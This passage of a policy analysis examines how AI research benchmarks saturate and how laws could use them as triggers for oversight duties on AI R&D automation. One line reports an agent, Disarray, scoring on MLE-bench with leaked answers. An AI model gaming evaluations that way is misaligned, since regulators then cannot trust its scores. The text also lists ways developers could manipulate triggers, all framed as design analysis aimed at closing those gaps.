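*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports a best CORE-Bench score of 21% in 2024. The corrected score was 95% in December 2025, 15 months after the suite came out. The monthly rise in log-odds is therefore (2.944 + 1.325)/15 = 0.285, and the window is 2.197/0.285, or about eight months. For MLE-bench, the same source reports 17% in October 2024 and 64% in February 2026. The monthly rise is (0.575 + 1.586)/16 = 0.135, and the window is about 16 months.

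Other choices of end point give very different answers:

| Suite and scores used | Monthly rise in log-odds | Months from 50% to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench, 21% to 95%: Claude Code, corrected grading | 0.285 | 8 |
| CORE-Bench, 21% to 78%: Claude Code, automatic grading | 0.173 | 13 |
| CORE-Bench, 21% to 42%: CORE-Agent, automatic grading | 0.067 | 33 |
| MLE-bench, 17% to 64%: February 2026 | 0.135 | 16 |
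| MLE-bench, 17% to 70.7%: November 2026 | 0.099 | 22 |
| RE-Bench, 3% to 97%: February 2025 to February 2026 | 0.579 | 4 |

All three CORE-Bench estimates use the same model, Opus 4.5, and results published within about a week of each other. Changing the scaffold shortens the window from 33 months to 13, and correcting the grading by hand shortens it further to eight. On MLE-bench, Famou-Agent's new scaffold similarly raised log-odds by 0.65 in under three months, a gain that would have taken nearly five months at the suite's average pace.

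Faulty tasks also cap the score at 1 − *f*, where *f* is the share of tasks that agents can't pass however good they are. CORE-Bench's maintainers found nine such tasks out of 45 when they first checked Opus 4.5's answers, which implies a cap of about 80%. Under automatic grading, agents might never have reached 90%, even though the forecasting model would have predicted a date for it. Shortcuts cause the opposite error by letting scores rise faster than ability.

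Two points can't establish a trend, because a straight line can be drawn through any two points. The scores in between suggest that these lines fit badly. The CORE-Bench line implies a best score of 86% in August 2025, when the best agent on the leaderboard had scored 51%. The MLE-bench line implies 86% in November 2026, when the best 24-hour result was 70.7%. Recalculating with that result moves the expected date for reaching 90% from February to December 2027. That probably overstates the slowdown, because another agent had reached the same score earlier in the year.

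The model is therefore useful for estimating whether a suite will last months or years, but not for setting an expiry date in a law.

### Writing the rule takes as long as the window

An EU delegated act enters into force three to six months after the Commission has drafted, consulted on and adopted it. In the United States, the Federal Reserve took about four months to propose and settle its 2026 stress-test scenarios, and eleven months for its wider reforms of the test. Federal law also normally requires at least 30 days between publishing a final rule and putting it into effect. The Federal Reserve's timelines give a realistic sense of scale, though one agency's experience doesn't show what is typical.

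The best score on CORE-Bench first passed 50% in August 2025. If the Commission had adopted a delegated act naming the benchmark that month, the act would have entered into force between November 2025 and February 2026. The maintainers declared the benchmark solved on 3 December 2025. An American rule proposed in August 2025, on the schedule of the stress-test reforms, would have arrived in July 2026.

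The model can also estimate when work on a successor has to begin. If the legal process takes *L* months, and the successor should be in force when agents reach 90%, an agency has to start at the score *p* for which

ln( *p*/(1 − *p*) ) = 2.197 − *gL*

| Suite | Start at this score if the process takes 3 months | 6 months | 11 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLE-bench | 86% | 80% | 67% |
| CORE-Bench | 79% | 62% | 28% |
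| RE-Bench | 61% | 22% | 1.5% |

These figures don't include the time needed to write the tasks. If a suite saturated as fast as RE-Bench, an agency on an eleven-month schedule would have to start on the replacement while AI agents could still do almost none of the original tasks. A law can avoid this by specifying the procedure for choosing tasks and leaving the tasks themselves out of the regulation.

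### Does saturation matter after a trigger has fired?

Arguably, none of this harms a trigger, because a trigger only has to separate models below its threshold from models above it. A duty that begins at 50% applies whether later models score 90% or 99%. The EU's computing threshold works this way. A model trained with a hundred times the threshold has the same legal status as one trained with twice the threshold.

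Akhtar and colleagues support part of this argument. They consider saturation neutral in itself, and good news if the test is valid and models really have mastered the task. A law that required a report once agents could reproduce published results from the original code could use CORE-Bench as its test. Saturation would not be a problem there, because the event the law was meant to detect would have happened.

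The argument fails when the test is only a stand-in for the threshold. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 10% chance that a model can automate AI research. Any such model would pass the suite, but a model without that ability might pass too, with probability *q*. After a pass, the chance that the model has the ability is

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9*q*)

If only 5% of models without the ability can pass, a pass raises the chance that a model has the ability from 10% to 69%, but if 95% of them can pass, it raises the chance to only 10.5%. Once nearly every new model passes, the regulator learns almost nothing about the threshold from the result.

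Nobody knows *q* when the first model passes, but later evidence suggests it was high for the research suites. Experts rejected both papers that an Opus 4.8 agent wrote in the shadow evaluation, although an older Claude model had already solved CORE-Bench. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* also cites a 2026 benchmark in which the best agents finished 20 of 97 complete scientific workflows.

How much saturation matters depends on what the trigger requires. If it only starts regular reporting, an early and possibly mistaken trigger is tolerable, and saturation afterwards does little harm. But if the law has further stages, such as an audit and then a halt to training, the regulator needs to know how far beyond the first stage a model has gone. Anthropic faced this problem in February 2026, when its model had passed the rule-out suite and the company fell back on a staff survey that METR found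 inadequate.

### Replacing a test at a set score

A law could require the agency to replace a suite once agents solve a stated share of it. Akhtar and colleagues recommend that, before releasing a benchmark, designers set criteria for revising or retiring it. Deciding early helps a regulator because nobody yet knows which companies will benefit.

The share needs a careful definition because it could mean the best agent's score or the fraction of tasks that at least one agent has solved. The CORE-Bench leaderboard tracks both, and the second can be much higher, as Nadgir and colleagues found when they compared GPT-5.4's results under several scaffolds. Using the second would start the replacement earlier.

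The main danger is that replacing a suite resets the trigger. If the new suite is harder and has the same pass mark, models that were about to incur a duty no longer are. A developer could hasten the replacement by publishing a very high score from an agent built specially for the test, so that the agency retires the suite before its trigger applies to the developer's main product. To prevent this, the duty has to begin at a lower score than the one that prompts replacement, and has to continue after the old suite is retired. The agency also has to link the new pass mark to the old one before the old suite saturates.

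Replacing a suite could also end the study of cost, reliability and scaffolds that Nadgir and colleagues recommend. A regulator could cheaply prevent this by continuing to run the old suite without attaching any duty to the results.

### Tasks held in reserve

Commissioning unused tasks in advance would remove most of the delay. The CORE-Bench team did this in 2024 with its private test set.

Tasks of the same difficulty go out of date together, whether or not anyone has seen them. Nadgir and colleagues built their 19-task set from other fields by starting with 30 tasks written at the same time as the original suite. Agents scored close to the maximum on the final version, so those older tasks had saturated even though the main benchmark never used them.

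In the log-odds model, a reserve of new tasks extends a benchmark's useful life only if they are harder than the current ones. If they are harder by *d*, they add *d*/*g* months. For example, if an agent that solves 80% of the current tasks would solve 20% of the reserve, *d* is 2.77, which adds about ten months at CORE-Bench's pace, 21 at MLE-bench's and five at RE-Bench's.

Many of the tasks would also be unusable. Nadgir and colleagues removed 12 of the 30 older tasks in the first round of checks and edited eight others. For the main suite, they considered 27 new candidates and kept ten. At that rate, an agency that wanted 40 usable tasks would have to commission about 108. Some would stop working while in storage, as one CORE-Bench task did when its dataset went offline.

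A reserve is also easy to corrupt. The people qualified to write difficult research tasks often work for developers or sell them training data, and a contractor could sell similar tasks to both the agency and a developer. The agency could reduce this risk by dividing the work among several contractors and checking whether any developer's models score unusually well on one contractor's tasks.

Even so, a small reserve of equally difficult tasks could help to detect contamination.

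### Triggers on the pace of progress

The law could use a rate with no natural maximum instead of a score. The rate could be how fast scores are rising or how much AI has sped up research.

Rates of improvement on a test are noisy. The standard error of a log-odds estimate from *n* tasks is about

1 / √( *n* *p*(1 − *p*) )

For 75 tasks and a score near 50%, the standard error in log-odds is 0.23, so the difference between two such scores has a 95% margin of about 0.64. At MLE-bench's average pace, log-odds would rise by about 0.81 in six months, so the measured pace could be between a fifth of the true pace and nearly twice it. Using the same tasks both times would narrow the margin, but gains from a new scaffold introduced between the two tests could still be mistaken for a surge in research ability.

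A trigger based on measured acceleration doesn't depend on benchmark suites, but it has other problems. Some of METR's estimates for Anthropic were above a doubling and others below, so a trigger set there could have fired or not depending on the method. A larger computing budget or an unusually slow baseline period could also cause false alarms. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) cites work by Erdil and Barnett, who argue that automating AI research would probably not speed up AI progress by itself. If they are right, the trigger could miss a real danger, because AI could take over nearly all of a company's research without setting it off.

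A developer could manipulate this clause more easily than any of the others because it holds nearly all the evidence. It could delay finishing a model, spread improvements over several releases, or choose a baseline that makes current progress look ordinary. An auditor with access to unreleased models would catch some of this. A large rise in reported acceleration could still be grounds for an investigation, but the estimates are too uncertain to be the sole basis for deciding whether a company must stop work.

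### A presumption when tests run out

The law could also presume that a model has crossed the threshold if no remaining test can show otherwise. Developers would then want good tests to exist, because without one they would have to show by other means that their model had not crossed it. Anthropic has voluntarily done something similar with its precautionary risk reports. *Claude Opus 4.5*, by thezvi, read the company's plans as expecting to treat later models as having in effect crossed the threshold for autonomy.

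One objection is that this presumption treats ignorance as evidence of danger. Tests can run out because evaluators lack money or because their tasks are faulty, and neither makes a model better at research. In early 2026, agents had passed or nearly passed several suites but still had serious weaknesses in judgement, so a presumption with severe consequences would have penalised companies for a shortage of tests.

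The presumption could also be too easy to escape, because it applies only when no unsaturated test exists, and one almost always does. In November 2026, for instance, the best agent in Chen and colleagues' results for PostTrainBench, the full version of the post-training test that OpenAI uses, averaged 41.8, while the official tuned versions of the same small models averaged 51.1. Singularity-Bench also had room above the human baseline. A developer could fund an extremely hard test that every model fails and argue that the presumption no longer applied. METR's evaluation-design task, on which every model scored zero, would technically qualify as an unsaturated test.

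The agency would therefore need to list the tests that count. Current models' scores on each test would have to vary, and each test would need a plausible connection to the threshold. Developers should be able to rebut the presumption with other evidence, such as an outside review or records of failed research work. This presumption suits duties to report or admit auditors much better than a duty to halt.

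### A sample clause and the scores from 2024 to 2026

These ideas could fit together as follows:

> 1. The agency lists at least three research task suites. When an agent first scores 50% on one, the agency starts preparing a harder successor.
> 2. When an agent scores 80% on a listed suite, the developer of its model must report within 30 days how it uses AI in its own research, and must let an outside auditor check the report.
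> 3. When agents have scored 80% on most of the listed suites and the successors are not ready, the agency presumes that the models behind those agents can automate AI research. A developer may rebut this with other evidence, and must report every month until it does.
> 4. Scores count whatever scaffold the agent uses and whether or not its model has been released. Independent reviewers may remove or re-mark faulty tasks, but must apply the same changes to every model. A developer's duties continue after a suite is replaced.

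Suppose this had applied from the start of 2025, with CORE-Bench Hard, RE-Bench and MLE-bench on the list.

| Suite | Work on a successor starts (50%) | Report and audit (80%) |
|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard | August 2025 at the earliest (51%) | December 2025 (95%) |
| RE-Bench | November 2025 (62%) | February 2026 (97%) |
| MLE-bench | December 2025 (51%) | Not by November 2026 (71%) |

Opus 4.5's results on CORE-Bench would have required Anthropic to submit the first report. The presumption would have followed in February 2026, when Opus 4.6 became the second model to pass 80% on a listed suite. An agency that needed eleven months to prepare a replacement would have had neither one ready. That same month, Anthropic concluded that it could no longer use its private suites to rule out that a model had reached its threshold for an entry-level researcher.

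Any mark from 63% to 95% gives the same dates for these two suites, so it matters little that 80% looks like a number chosen after seeing the scores. The choice of suites matters much more. With MLE-bench alone, an 80% mark would still not have triggered the clause by November 2026, even counting the 77.8% scored by Disarray, an agent that used leaked answers.

The timing of the first report would also have depended on grading and scaffolds. Without the power to correct faulty tasks, the agency would have recorded 78% for Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench, and the first report would have come later. Better scaffolds might have led to an earlier report. GPT-5, released by OpenAI in August 2025, later scored 84.6% on the corrected suite in Codex CLI. That result used a newer scaffold and some different tasks, so it doesn't prove that GPT-5 would have passed in August, but the warning may have been up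 to four months late.

The clause also doesn't specify which company would have to report when a system combines models from several, as Disarray does with models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. If all three had to report, anyone could impose that duty on a competitor by including its model in an agent. It would be better for the agency to repeat the test with each company's model alone before requiring a report.

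The December alarm would have been correct if it meant only that agents could reproduce published results. As a warning about automated research, it would have given regulators information about Anthropic's internal use of AI roughly ten months before METR measured a clear acceleration there. The February presumption would probably have been a false alarm, since METR accepted that Opus 4.6 was not close to automating AI research. Under the sample clause, Anthropic would have had to produce a few unnecessary monthly reports. If the presumption had required Anthropic to halt training, the company might have had to wait until May, when METR published the outside review that best supported its case.
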